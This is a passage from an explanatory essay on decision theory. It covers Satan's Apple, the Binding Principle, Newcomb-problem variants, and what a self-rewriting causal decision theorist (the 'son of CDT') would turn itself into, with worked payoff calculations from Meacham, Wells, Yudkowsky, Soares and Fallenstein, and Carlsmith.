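A CDT agent may need such an option even when nobody is predicting her. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give the example of Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes in a couple of minutes. Eve likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden.

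Meacham supplies numbers. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to her, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Expulsion costs her 10. So:

Taking no pieces: 0

Taking only the first *n* pieces: 1 − (1/2)ⁿ

Taking every piece: 1 − 10 = −9

When Satan offers the first piece, Eve reasons that if she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing this one won't save her, and if she is going to take only finitely many, one more does no harm. Either way, she is 1/2 better off with the piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and, as she can foresee from the start, ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused everything.

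If Eve had to decide on all the pieces at once, she would be in no danger. A hundred pieces are better than ten and a thousand are better than a hundred, but with infinitely many options there may be no best one, so she should choose some large number. A choice that is better piece by piece needn't be part of a good overall plan. She is in much the same position if Satan offers the pieces one at a time but she can bind herself at the first offer.

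Suppose instead that she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece. Deciding to stop at a million pieces doesn't help, because Satan will then offer her the next one, and she will have the same reason to take it as before. Even a binding device that left only a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, independently of the others, would fail, because she would slip infinitely often with probability 1.

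To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues imagine infinitely many advisers deciding for Eve, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Each adviser cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37, and the others should do the same with theirs. An evidential decision theorist might tell him to refuse, if the advisers are so alike that his refusal would be evidence of theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues reject that advice because they are causal decision theorists. Meacham avoids the complication by assuming that Eve's choices are no evidence about one another, in which case an agent who follows evidential decision theory also takes the whole apple.

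Philosophers already knew that binding helps people who expect their values to change, such as Ulysses on his way to the Sirens. But Eve's values stay the same, and she never makes a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that being unable to bind oneself is not a deficiency in rationality. People who lack this ability may be "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also decline to call Eve's sequence of choices irrational when each choice is rational. Decisions come one at a time, and they think decision theory gives no grounds for criticizing a person who gets each one right.

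Others have found this harder to accept. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them poorer with nothing in return. Philosophers usually raise that objection against people with circular preferences, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises the verdict on Eve into the *Binding Principle*. If a theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed in correspondence that this was their view. Elga pointed out why the principle needs a restriction. Under a theory on which people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't, the second group would get terrible advice, yet the unrestricted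 principle wouldn't count this against the theory. One way to exclude such theories is to apply the principle only to theories whose advice depends solely on the agent's current beliefs, values and options.

The Binding Principle changes the argument about why two-boxers aren't rich. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational choices. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. A more ambitious reply is that EDT agents also do badly in some problems, so one-boxers shouldn't claim to do better. For example, when both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent takes both and usually finds one of them empty. But she would have bound herself beforehand if she could, so under the principle her poverty doesn't count against EDT.

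Arntzenius produced another example in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox are about to play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game the agent bets on one of the teams:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Gain $1 | Lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Lose $1 | Gain $2 |

Just before she bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose the bet. A CDT agent ignores this, because it has no causal bearing on the game, and backs the Yankees every time:

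0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, or a gain of $7 over the series

An EDT agent pays attention. If she hears that she will win, she prefers to win $2 on the Red Sox rather than $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers to lose $1 on the Red Sox rather than $2 on the Yankees. So she always backs the weaker team:

0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game, or a loss of $7 over the series

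If she could bind herself before the predictor spoke, she would commit to the Yankees and expect to gain $7 as well. So the Binding Principle excuses EDT here too.

EDT may not need the excuse, because later writers found a flaw in the example. Wells explains in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the example mixes the agent's points of view before and after the announcement. Before it, she expects bets on the Red Sox to lose money, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. After it, EDT does recommend them, and by then she rightly expects to do better betting on the Red Sox than on the Yankees.

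The CDT agent's steady $7 is also doubtful. Suppose she hears that she will lose and, knowing herself, expects to back the Yankees. She must then infer that the Red Sox will win, so she would rather back them. Under CDT, she should back the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win, and she can't be that confident while expecting to back them and lose. Wells concludes that she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as an EDT agent would.

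### Predictions made before birth

Meacham also imagines a predictor that made its forecast before the agent was born. As with the predictor that works from genes, a CDT agent can't bind herself early enough to influence it, so she almost certainly leaves with $1,000, while an EDT agent almost certainly gets the million. CDT agents are therefore poorer even when they can bind themselves, and the Binding Principle doesn't excuse that. Although three causal decision theorists proposed the principle, it helps EDT more than CDT.

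A two-boxer might try to use the same kind of case against EDT. Suppose the agent's first beliefs include what is in both boxes. She is never ignorant of the contents, so binding herself is never good news. An EDT agent therefore takes both boxes and ends up just as poor.

Meacham answers that the two cases differ in what the agents could expect. "Why ain'cha rich?" is an embarrassing question for an agent who could expect in advance to be richer if she did one thing, but then does another. An EDT agent born knowing that the box is empty was never in that position, because she has always correctly expected $0 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing.

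The two-boxer could add that the forecast came from a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time, so one-boxers have better prospects whatever the agent believes. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know about the process, the example merely depends on her ignorance. If she does know, her initial beliefs should have matched the chances, and it is no surprise that people who ignore known chances do badly.

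This answer defends EDT, but a causal decision theorist may still deny that a prediction made before birth counts against CDT. Wells describes a game in which the million goes to people whom an observer judges to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed players tend to take one box and green-eyed players tend to take both. The one-boxers get much richer, but only because of their eyes, and they would have been richer still by taking both boxes. Wells thinks that Newcomb's predictor, who might look for some property of the brain, likewise gives some people an opportunity that it denies to others. An evidential decision theorist can reply that players in Wells's game know their own eye colour before they choose, so they learn nothing new from taking one box, whereas players in Newcomb's problem don't know what the predictor found.

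Greene also sets aside the case in which the prediction came before the agent's birth, despite preferring to judge decision theories by their results, a preference that might be expected to favor the agents who end up rich. In this case, the agent's adopting one theory or another can't have caused what is in the box, so comparing rich and poor agents tests whatever produced them, not how they decide.

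### Whether a theory would choose itself

Suppose an agent could choose a strategy for all her future decisions. A theory is *self-recommending* if, by its own way of calculating, following it is among the best strategies she could choose. Meacham takes this idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, but excludes some failures that don't matter. An agent may know that a coin landed heads, and also know that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better with a rule that always bets on heads than with a sound theory applied to her faulty later beliefs. Or she may care about other people's happiness now but expect to care only about money later. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same values, and follow whichever rule they adopt.

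Both theories still fail, because an agent who follows either one can expect to do better by following a different rule. Before an EDT agent looks into the transparent boxes, she expects $11,000 from following EDT and $990,000 from a rule of taking only the million-dollar box whatever she sees. A CDT agent in Eve's place expects −9 from following CDT and almost 1 from a rule of stopping after a hundred pieces.

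If these agents can bind themselves, both theories pass. Under EDT, the first agent should commit herself before she looks, and under CDT, Eve should commit herself to a finite number of pieces. Each agent then follows her theory by binding herself, so no rival rule gives a better result. If the Binding Principle is true, it doesn't matter that both theories fail for agents who cannot bind themselves.

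Wells finds EDT's failure more troubling. Infinite sequences of decisions may give a rational person good reason to arrange not to behave rationally, but the transparent boxes involve only a couple of decisions. The agent stays rational, loses no information and keeps her values, yet by EDT's standards she should still follow another theory. But CDT has the same trouble in a finite problem. If a CDT agent hears about the opaque box the day before the scan, then by CDT's standards she would be better off as a one-boxer, even though she too will keep her reason, memory and values.

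### The case against the principle

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because it resembles another excuse for CDT that few people have found convincing. That excuse concerns Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has an appointment with him tomorrow and chose the city weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man would go. CDT gives him no stable advice, because deciding on either city gives him reason to think that Death is there and that he should go to the other.

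Some defenders of CDT answer that the instability tends to disappear if the man can perform a *mixed act*, letting a chance device decide. If he tosses a coin that Death can't predict, he has a 50% chance of living. On this view, bad results that arise only for people without mixed acts don't count against a theory. Meacham replies that a man with such a coin faces a different decision problem, with infinitely many options instead of two (one for each possible weighting of the coin) and a much better chance of survival. The coin would be useful, as omniscience would be, but a theory still has to give sensible advice to people who have neither.

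Meacham says the same of binding. In a longer version of the story, the man is in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still outside. Each time he gets closer to one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. He wanders like this for four hours, tired and thirsty, and then hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could have bound himself to one of them at the start, he would have spent the afternoon in a tavern. By the Binding Principle, then, the case doesn't count against CDT. But the man can't bind himself, and CDT's advice to him is no better because it would have served him well if he could.

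A weaker principle is more plausible, namely that it is unfair to blame one theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. Meacham accepts this, but it doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other theories avoid these results. A rule that tells people to act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act lets Eve stop in time and lets people profit from the transparent boxes. Meacham concludes that the bad results count against CDT and EDT, though one of them may still be the best theory overall.

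Wells agrees, and adds an argument based on a game that avoids the flaw in the baseball bets. A fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, though paying seems silly. A predictor with no influence over the contents has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for nothing. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor set it by tossing a coin. She must look at the light before she decides, unless she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

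If the predictor is perfect, an EDT agent who has seen the light calculates these expected results:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for nothing | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, paying guarantees the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off if it had expected her to pay for a bill. When the light is off, taking the box without paying guarantees the bill. So she pays whatever she sees, and loses $2,000 on average. Knowing this in advance, she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box without paying for it, which cuts her average loss to $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box without paying and gains $1,000 on average.

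An EDT agent who could bind herself would also take the box for nothing and gain $1,000, so the Binding Principle excuses EDT once more. Wells objects that the CDT agent can't bind herself either, yet she makes money. So that inability can't explain why only the EDT agent does badly. The coin also gives both agents the same chance of a cheque, so the EDT agent can't complain of unequal opportunities, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Wells's argument can be used against CDT in Satan's Apple, where someone who follows a different rule may stay in the Garden even though she can't bind herself any more than Eve can.

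Greene suggests that a consistent causal decision theorist should not excuse the theory by blaming Eve's disaster on her inability to bind herself. Taking each piece is the best choice available to her at that moment. If a theory of rationality is only about getting the best results from each act, its defenders can admit that it leads her to disaster without offering an excuse. Greene suspects that Arntzenius and colleagues offer one because they, too, are somewhat inclined to reject a theory that leads its followers to disaster.

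Schwarz accepts the parallel between binding and mixed acts but doesn't share Meacham's view of mixed acts. Schwarz has argued that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and has some sympathy for the idea that they must also be able to bind themselves. This goes further than Arntzenius and colleagues, who denied that being unable to bind oneself was a deficiency in rationality. If that idea is right, Eve falls short of the ideal, and what happens to her may not count against a theory of ideal choice. Meacham would reply, as he does about mixed acts, that people want to know how agents like themselves should act.

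The ability to randomize and the ability to bind oneself both depend on circumstances outside the agent's control. Tossing a coin doesn't help against a Death who can predict the result, and even an ideal agent can't benefit from binding herself if she first hears of Newcomb's boxes too late to influence the prediction.

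## What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

A binding device usually fixes one choice, so an agent has to know which choice to fix. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure could prepare for all its future predictors, including ones it has never heard of. People can't do this at will, but a computer program might be able to, and it is mostly people who think about artificial intelligence who ask what a CDT agent would turn itself into. They call the answer the *son of CDT*.

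### Reena and Gloria

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considered causal and evidential agents that can either stay as they are or start imitating a timeless decision-maker. He claimed that they would choose to imitate it "on a large class of problems". Timeless decision theory (TDT) is an early member of the logical decision theory (LDT) family and a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). Agents that follow TDT take one box in Newcomb's problem.

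The class consists of what Yudkowsky calls decision-determined problems, in which an agent's payoff depends on what it decides, or would decide, but not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor cares only whether the agent will take one box, not why. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who is ideal for such problems. She works out the payoff for being the kind of agent who makes each possible decision, then makes the decision with the highest payoff, so in Newcomb's problem she takes one box.

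He then introduces Reena, a causal decision theorist who can keep her resolutions. If Reena knows that Newcomb's problem is coming, she resolves to take one box. If she knows only that some decision-determined problem is coming, she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. If she thinks she might land in the middle of one without warning, she resolves to copy Gloria in every such problem she meets. With this last resolution, Yudkowsky writes, Reena "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

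The last step goes too far. Reena makes resolutions because they cause predictors to expect one-boxing. But if she unexpectedly finds herself already in a problem, the predictor may have gathered its information before she made any resolution. In that case her resolution can't have caused the forecast, and by her own standards copying Gloria just costs her $1,000.

Yudkowsky seems to have been aware of the difficulty. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an outline he posted online in 2009, he said that CDT turns into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". The later paper is also cautious in places, saying that a causal agent expecting Newcomb's problem would prefer CDT with a one-boxing exception to CDT itself, but might prefer some third procedure to either.

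The claim has to be limited to decision-determined problems because, without that limit, an agent could have reason to turn into almost anything. Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. The superintelligence reads minds, so choosing the right box for another reason won't save her. A program could save the child by adding an exception to its code that applies for one hour on one day in 2109. This would be sensible, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is the right way to make decisions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, makes the same point with a superintelligence that pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false.

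### The 7 a.m. rule

Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes more exactly what CDT turns into. Suppose a program has always followed CDT and at 7 a.m. gains the ability to rewrite its own code. It would rewrite itself to one-box with any predictor that scans it after 7 a.m. and to two-box with any predictor that scanned it before. Yudkowsky sums up the result as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am".

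The successor takes both boxes if the predictor reached its conclusion at 6 a.m., before the program rewrote itself at 7, even if the predictor doesn't fill the boxes until 9. A good predictor can still work out at 6 that the program will rewrite itself and what the new code will do. The program accepts this, but it believes nothing it writes at 7 can cause what the predictor concluded at 6.

It treats copies of itself in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work through a case in which somebody copies the agent and the two copies then play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

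| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 each | Agent 0, copy 3 |
| Agent defects | Agent 3, copy 0 | 1 each |

If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it should turn itself into a cooperator. The copy will then be a cooperator too, because of what the agent did, and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses this chance but gets another one after the copying, CDT recommends no change. Let *p* be the probability that the copy will cooperate, which the agent can no longer influence:

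Cooperating: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defecting: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

So the agent stays as it is and defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1. The result is the same even if both gain the power to rewrite themselves at the same moment and write identical new code. Yudkowsky's program would defect against a clone made at 6 a.m., even though both adopt the same decision theory at 7.

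Soares and Fallenstein explain the agent's change of mind without assuming that its preferences change. A CDT agent always counts the effects of its options from the present onwards, so at 8 a.m. it ignores some connections that it took into account at 7. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an agent that prepares for Newcomb's problem by paying $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. If the agent later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it will pay another $100 to do so, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

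The son of CDT doesn't have this conflict because it keeps counting from the moment of the rewrite, which Arbital's short encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* calls "a special moment of magical significance". If the successor builds its own successor at noon, that one will also count from 7 a.m., because counting from noon would give up the first successor's influence over a predictor that scanned it at 10 a.m.

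The 7 a.m. rule is a simplification, because the successor's choice depends on whether the rewrite influenced the prediction, not on when the prediction was made. According to Arbital, the successor acts as if it controls things logically correlated with its actions, provided that its own creation helped to cause them. Suppose a predictor copies the old code at 6:59 and studies it at noon. The predictor makes its forecast after the rewrite, but the rewrite did not affect the forecast, so the successor two-boxes. The successor also ignores its correlation with an identical program that is too far away for any signal from the rewrite to have reached it.

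People who try to commit themselves by reasoning run into the same limit. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader imagines Alice and Bob, who firmly believe in CDT. They agree that they should commit to one-boxing in case they ever meet a predictor. After some mathematics, they arrive at something much like a logical decision theory without ever having doubted CDT. Another reader replies that they have arrived at the son of CDT. They will one-box if the predictor studied them after their conversation, but they will still two-box if it studied them beforehand, even if it could predict how the conversation would end. Vladimir Nesov adds that a CDT agent keeps losing concern for whatever it can no longer cause, and that rewriting itself "stops further loss, but doesn't reverse past loss".

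### An early predictor and a late one

Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem twice this afternoon, with a different pair of boxes and a different predictor each time. It is now 7 a.m. The early predictor scanned the agent at 6 a.m., and the late predictor will scan it at 8 a.m. Each predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does to itself between the two scans. The agent has three options. It can stay unchanged, in which case it will take both boxes each time. It can build a *selective* successor, which one-boxes only with the late predictor. Or it can build an *unconditional* one-boxer, which one-boxes with both.

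Let *a* be the probability that the early predictor's opaque box is, or will be, full. The scan is over, so a CDT agent uses the same *a* to evaluate all three options. With the late predictor, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as before. The totals are:

Unchanged: ($1,000,000 × a + $1,000) + $11,000 = $1,000,000 × a + $12,000

Selective successor: ($1,000,000 × a + $1,000) + $990,000 = $1,000,000 × a + $991,000

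Unconditional one-boxer: $1,000,000 × a + $990,000

The selective successor is worth $979,000 more than staying unchanged, so a CDT agent would pay up to that much for a device that binds it to one-box with the late predictor. The selective successor is also worth exactly $1,000 more than the unconditional one-boxer, whatever the value of *a*, because it takes the money in the early predictor's transparent box.

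An agent that knows itself can estimate *a*. It will build the selective successor, and the early predictor has very probably foreseen this, so *a* is 1%. The agent therefore values the selective successor at $1,001,000 and the unconditional one-boxer at $1,000,000.

An EDT agent may see the choice quite differently. Suppose it treats its choice of successor as evidence about what the early predictor found at 6 a.m. If it learned that it was going to build an unconditional one-boxer, it would be 99% confident that both opaque boxes will be full:

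Two-boxing with both: $11,000 + $11,000 = $22,000

Selective successor: $11,000 + $990,000 = $1,001,000

Unconditional one-boxer: $990,000 + $990,000 = $1,980,000

So it wants to one-box with both predictors, and it can do this without rewriting anything, since EDT already recommends one-boxing in each case.

| Successor | Value to a CDT agent, with *a* at 1% | Value to an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
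| Two-boxes with both | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Selective | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Unconditional one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 |

The two theories assign the same value to the successor that the CDT agent builds. Their values for the successor it rejects differ by $980,000, because the EDT agent treats choosing that successor as evidence that the early box is full, while the CDT agent leaves *a* at 1%.

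The EDT agent's preference depends on its not yet knowing what the early predictor did. Suppose that predictor has filled its box and the agent looked inside at 6:30. The agent's choice of successor then gives it no evidence about the contents, so it prefers the selective successor by the same $1,000. The same is true if the agent knows its own code well enough to work out what the scan must have shown. An EDT agent's successor therefore respects correlations only with facts that the agent hadn't learned when it rewrote itself.

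An EDT agent has a motive to rewrite itself if it will later learn too much, as it will with transparent boxes. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that EDT is unstable in much the same way as CDT.

### Whether it would simply build an LDT agent

The unconditional one-boxer does what an LDT agent would do with both predictors. Some people have argued online that a CDT agent would build an LDT agent instead of adopting the 7 a.m. rule. In one version of the argument, the CDT agent wants only to make paperclips. LDT agents collect more money than selective agents from predictors that scanned them before 7 a.m., and money buys paperclips. A CDT agent picks whatever causes the most paperclips, so it should replace itself with an LDT agent.

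The premise about money is true. In the example, agents that build unconditional one-boxers average $1,980,000, and agents that build selective successors average $1,001,000. But a CDT agent chooses between successors by what building each one would cause, and building either one wouldn't cause the early predictor to fill the box. If the agent chose by comparing the averages instead, it would already be a one-boxer in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and wouldn't need a successor.

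A CDT agent would add an exception for old predictors because the exception is worth $1,000 every time it applies. If the more complicated code costs over $1,000 more to write and run, the agent in the example will build the unconditional one-boxer instead. An agent that expected to meet fifty old predictors would accept an extra cost of up to $50,000.

The paperclip argument also works if creating a successor makes the early predictor scan again, and the argument's proposer turned out to have been assuming this. The second scan moves the cut-off to after 7 a.m., so the agent's choice of successor helps cause both forecasts. The CDT agent then gets the same figures as the EDT agent and builds the unconditional one-boxer, which is now worth $979,000 more than the selective one.

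The second scan doesn't have to be certain. Let *q* be the probability that the early predictor looks again, and suppose that the successor won't be able to tell whether it did. One-boxing with that predictor costs $1,000, and if there is a second scan it raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%:

Gain from one-boxing with the early predictor = $980,000 × q − $1,000

This is positive if *q* is more than 1 in 980. The same calculation applies to a predictor that scanned the agent only once, at an unknown time, if *q* is the probability that the scan came after the rewrite. So a successor that doesn't know when the predictor scanned it will take both boxes only if it is almost certain that the scan came before the rewrite. In practice, it might behave like an LDT agent most of the time.

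A CDT agent might also have only two options, to stay unchanged or to become an LDT agent. In the example, becoming an LDT agent is worth $978,000 more:

($1,000,000 × a + $990,000) − ($1,000,000 × a + $12,000) = $978,000

Yudkowsky described this choice in 2010, when he compared remaining a causal decision-maker with imitating a timeless one. His claim is correct for an agent that has only those two options and expects enough of its predictors to scan it in the future. An agent that can write any code has better options and will choose the selective successor if the extra code costs less than $1,000.

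### Dating the commitment earlier

Some people who dislike the 7 a.m. rule have suggested that an agent could instead do whatever a CDT agent would have wanted to commit to at some much earlier time, such as before its own creation or even before the universe began. If earlier and later commitments conflict, the agent follows the earliest one. This agent one-boxes with the early predictor, because a CDT agent would have wanted to commit to that at 5 a.m. It also cooperates with a clone made at 6 a.m.

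A CDT agent wouldn't adopt this rule at 7 a.m., because it would expect the rule to cost it $1,000 with the early predictor. But people deciding which theory to accept, or which to program into a machine, could still adopt it. The rule appears to give them the answers of a logical decision theory using only ordinary causation, and so to avoid the problem of working out what would follow if a computation had a different output.

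The rule works as long as the correlation between two agents has a common cause and the imaginary commitment comes early enough to influence it. A clone resembles the original because somebody copied the original's code, and a predictor's forecast matches the choice because the predictor studied the agent. But two agents might reason the same way without any such shared history.

Suppose two alien species build AI systems very soon after the universe begins, so far apart that no signal could have passed between them. By chance, the two programs are identical. They spread through space until they meet and must play a prisoner's dilemma. Each will do whatever the other does, so an LDT agent would cooperate. An agent with a back-dated commitment asks what it would have been best to commit to at an earlier time, but however far back it goes, its commitment would have had no effect on the other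 program. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as a CDT agent deciding after the copying, 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Both programs defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

This extreme case is meant to separate shared history from shared reasoning, which nearly always go together, and nobody offers it as a forecast. A causal decision theorist can accept the result and say that each program was right to defect, since it couldn't influence the other. The case is more awkward for someone who back-dated the commitment to get the same answers as LDT. One defender of back-dating first said that the two programs should defect, but later agreed that an AI should cooperate if it discovers that its opponent happens to share its code. To say this, the defender had to appeal to something other than an earlier commitment.

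If the aliens' programs were only roughly alike, an LDT agent would need to know how strongly its decision was linked to the other's. This is the problem of drawing FDT's graph, which remains unsolved. The defender of back-dating thought the link between any two living people would be negligible.

Carlsmith gives an argument for cooperating that doesn't mention commitments. He uses the twins in separate rooms again, with the same payoffs, but now they are perfect copies of a deterministic program and their rooms have identical contents. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. They could not write different words even if offered ten million dollars. Each will therefore get $1,000,000 if they cooperate or $1,000 if they defect, and Carlsmith thinks that each should obviously cooperate. He points out that this argument is just as good after the copying as before it. If he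 is right, we don't need to ask what the copies would have committed to beforehand to conclude that they should cooperate.

### What the successor shows about CDT

Yudkowsky thinks the son of CDT is an embarrassment for CDT, because causal decision theorists have to study both rational choice and the complicated, supposedly irrational procedure that a rational agent would force on its future self. LDT's followers need to study only rational choice, since an LDT agent wants to keep using the procedure it already has.

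But a theory can approve of itself and still be a bad theory. Yudkowsky's example is "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which tells people to choose whichever option comes first alphabetically. If its followers had to choose between it, causal decision theory and logical decision theory, they would choose it again. So besides arguing that logical decision theory is stable, Yudkowsky argues that agents who follow it do well in a wider range of problems.

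Timeless decision theory (TDT) isn't always stable either. A reader replied to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with a game for three programs. Two of them follow TDT and cannot change themselves. The agent submits the third, and the other two can see its code. Each program may then have to play a prisoner's dilemma against either of the others, with equal probability. The payoffs are 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

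Suppose the agent submits a program that always defects. A TDT program has an even chance of meeting this defector or the other TDT program, which will do the same as it does:

Cooperating: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5

Defecting: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

So the TDT programs cooperate, and the defector gets 6 from whichever one it meets. If the agent had submitted another TDT program, all three would have cooperated and it would have got 5. Even an agent that follows TDT should therefore submit a defector, or turn itself into one if it has to play in person. Yudkowsky answered that the game falls outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the TDT programs respond to how the third program's decision depends on theirs, not just to what it decides. But he called the game an interesting dilemma, and wondered whether the TDT programs could deter people from submitting defectors by not cooperating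 with them.

"Son of CDT" and "son of EDT" also have two drawbacks as descriptions of a decision theory. They are opaque, because to predict what the successor will do, one first has to work out what its parent would build, and the successor may be much harder to understand than the parent. They are also unmotivated. Philosophers have given reasons for liking CDT, such as the argument about the friend who can see into the boxes, but these aren't reasons for liking whatever CDT turns into, and the successor's lack of a separate name suggests that it has no good arguments of its own.

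The idea is more useful for understanding what it means to be updateless. Some of the observations that an updateless agent sets aside are the results of calculations. For example, it might want to choose its policy as if it didn't know the millionth digit of π, but it may calculate the digit while working out which policy is best. One solution is to have a part of the agent with very little computing power choose the policy. Whatever that part can calculate counts as known. For harder calculations, the policy specifies what to do for each possible result.

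An agent that starts small, gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself will do something like this anyway. While it is still small, it chooses the program it will run when it is bigger. Its later self follows a policy the small agent chose before it could do the harder calculations, so the later self is updateless about their results. The later self is also, by definition, the son of the earlier one, so on this account the son of CDT is an updateless version of CDT. Other theories have updateless versions of the same kind. It is still hard to decide how much computing power the small agent should have when it makes its choice. With too little, it may choose badly, and with too much, it may learn things it would have done better to ignore.

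Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent can stop its later selves from changing their minds by choosing a policy once and for all instead of choosing each act as it comes. They don't think this is enough, because the agent still judges the policy by its causal effects from the date of the choice. To do well with older predictors, it would also have to reason as LDT agents do. They worry that anyone with a copy of the original code could exploit a successor that doesn't reason this way.

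Someone who trusts CDT has little reason to worry about what a CDT agent would turn itself into. Building a successor is a decision like any other, so anyone who trusts the agent's decisions should also trust this one, even if the successor is hard to understand. Distrust of the agent's decisions would be a problem even before it built a successor. On this view, the agent's designers don't need to work out in advance what the son of CDT would be like, since a CDT agent will look for the best program it can run.

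A one-boxer will reply that the CDT agent chooses the program with the best causal effects, and that this is the wrong criterion. In the example with two predictors, agents that build unconditional one-boxers end up $979,000 richer, on average. The causal decision theorist gives the same answer as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

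## Commitments made after the predictor has acted

Suppose someone offers an agent the one-box device only after the predictor has scanned her. A day earlier, CDT, EDT and FDT would all have let her accept it. After the scan, a CDT agent no longer wants the commitment, an EDT agent wants it until she learns what the box holds, and an FDT agent still favours one-boxing even after learning that.

### When each theory stops favouring the commitment

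An agent who is sure she will one-box anyway doesn't need a commitment device, which makes the theories hard to compare. So suppose she must sign one of two bonds, one committing her to take only the opaque box and the other to take both boxes. The day before the scan, she values the one-box bond $979,000 more than the other, whichever theory she follows.

A minute after the scan, a CDT agent prefers the two-box bond by $1,000, because nothing she signs can now affect the forecast.

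The scan makes no difference to an EDT agent. Signing the one-box bond afterwards is still strong evidence that the box will contain the money, as long as the predictor is as reliable about people who sign late as about people who wait and choose. Neither she nor followers of the other two theories care when the money goes into the box.

Many people feel that it does matter. Carlsmith is a one-boxer, but he feels more inclined to two-box if the predictor is his great-grandfather, who was right only 80% of the time, died long ago and left the boxes in the attic. With these odds, EDT still favours one-boxing:

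One-boxing: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

Two-boxing: 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000

Carlsmith suspects that the temptation comes from thinking about what happens next. Suppose an EDT agent leaves the other box in the attic, carries the opaque box downstairs and opens it. She now knows what it held, so fetching the $1,000 can't be evidence that it was empty, and she goes back up. If her great-grandfather was forecasting whether she would *ever* take the $1,000, she is a two-boxer and should expect $201,000. So before opening the box, she would pay up to $599,000 to have the attic locked for good. A CDT agent wouldn't want it locked even for free, and an FDT agent would leave the $1,000 there without a lock.

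| When she signs | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | One-box bond, by $979,000 | One-box bond, by $979,000 | One-box bond, by $979,000 |
| After the cut-off, before the boxes are filled | Two-box bond, by $1,000 | One-box bond, by $979,000 | One-box bond, by $979,000 |
| After the boxes are filled, contents unknown | Two-box bond, by $1,000 | One-box bond, by $979,000 | One-box bond, by $979,000 |
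| After she sees the million | Two-box bond, by $1,000 | Two-box bond, by $1,000 | One-box bond, by $979,010 |

The FDT figure is $10 higher in the last row because that row uses Drescher's transparent boxes. An FDT agent who sees the million doesn't doubt that it is there. Her $979,010 is the difference in expected payoff between two ways her decision procedure could respond to seeing the million, one of which nearly always leads to an empty box.

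### How self-knowledge moves EDT towards CDT

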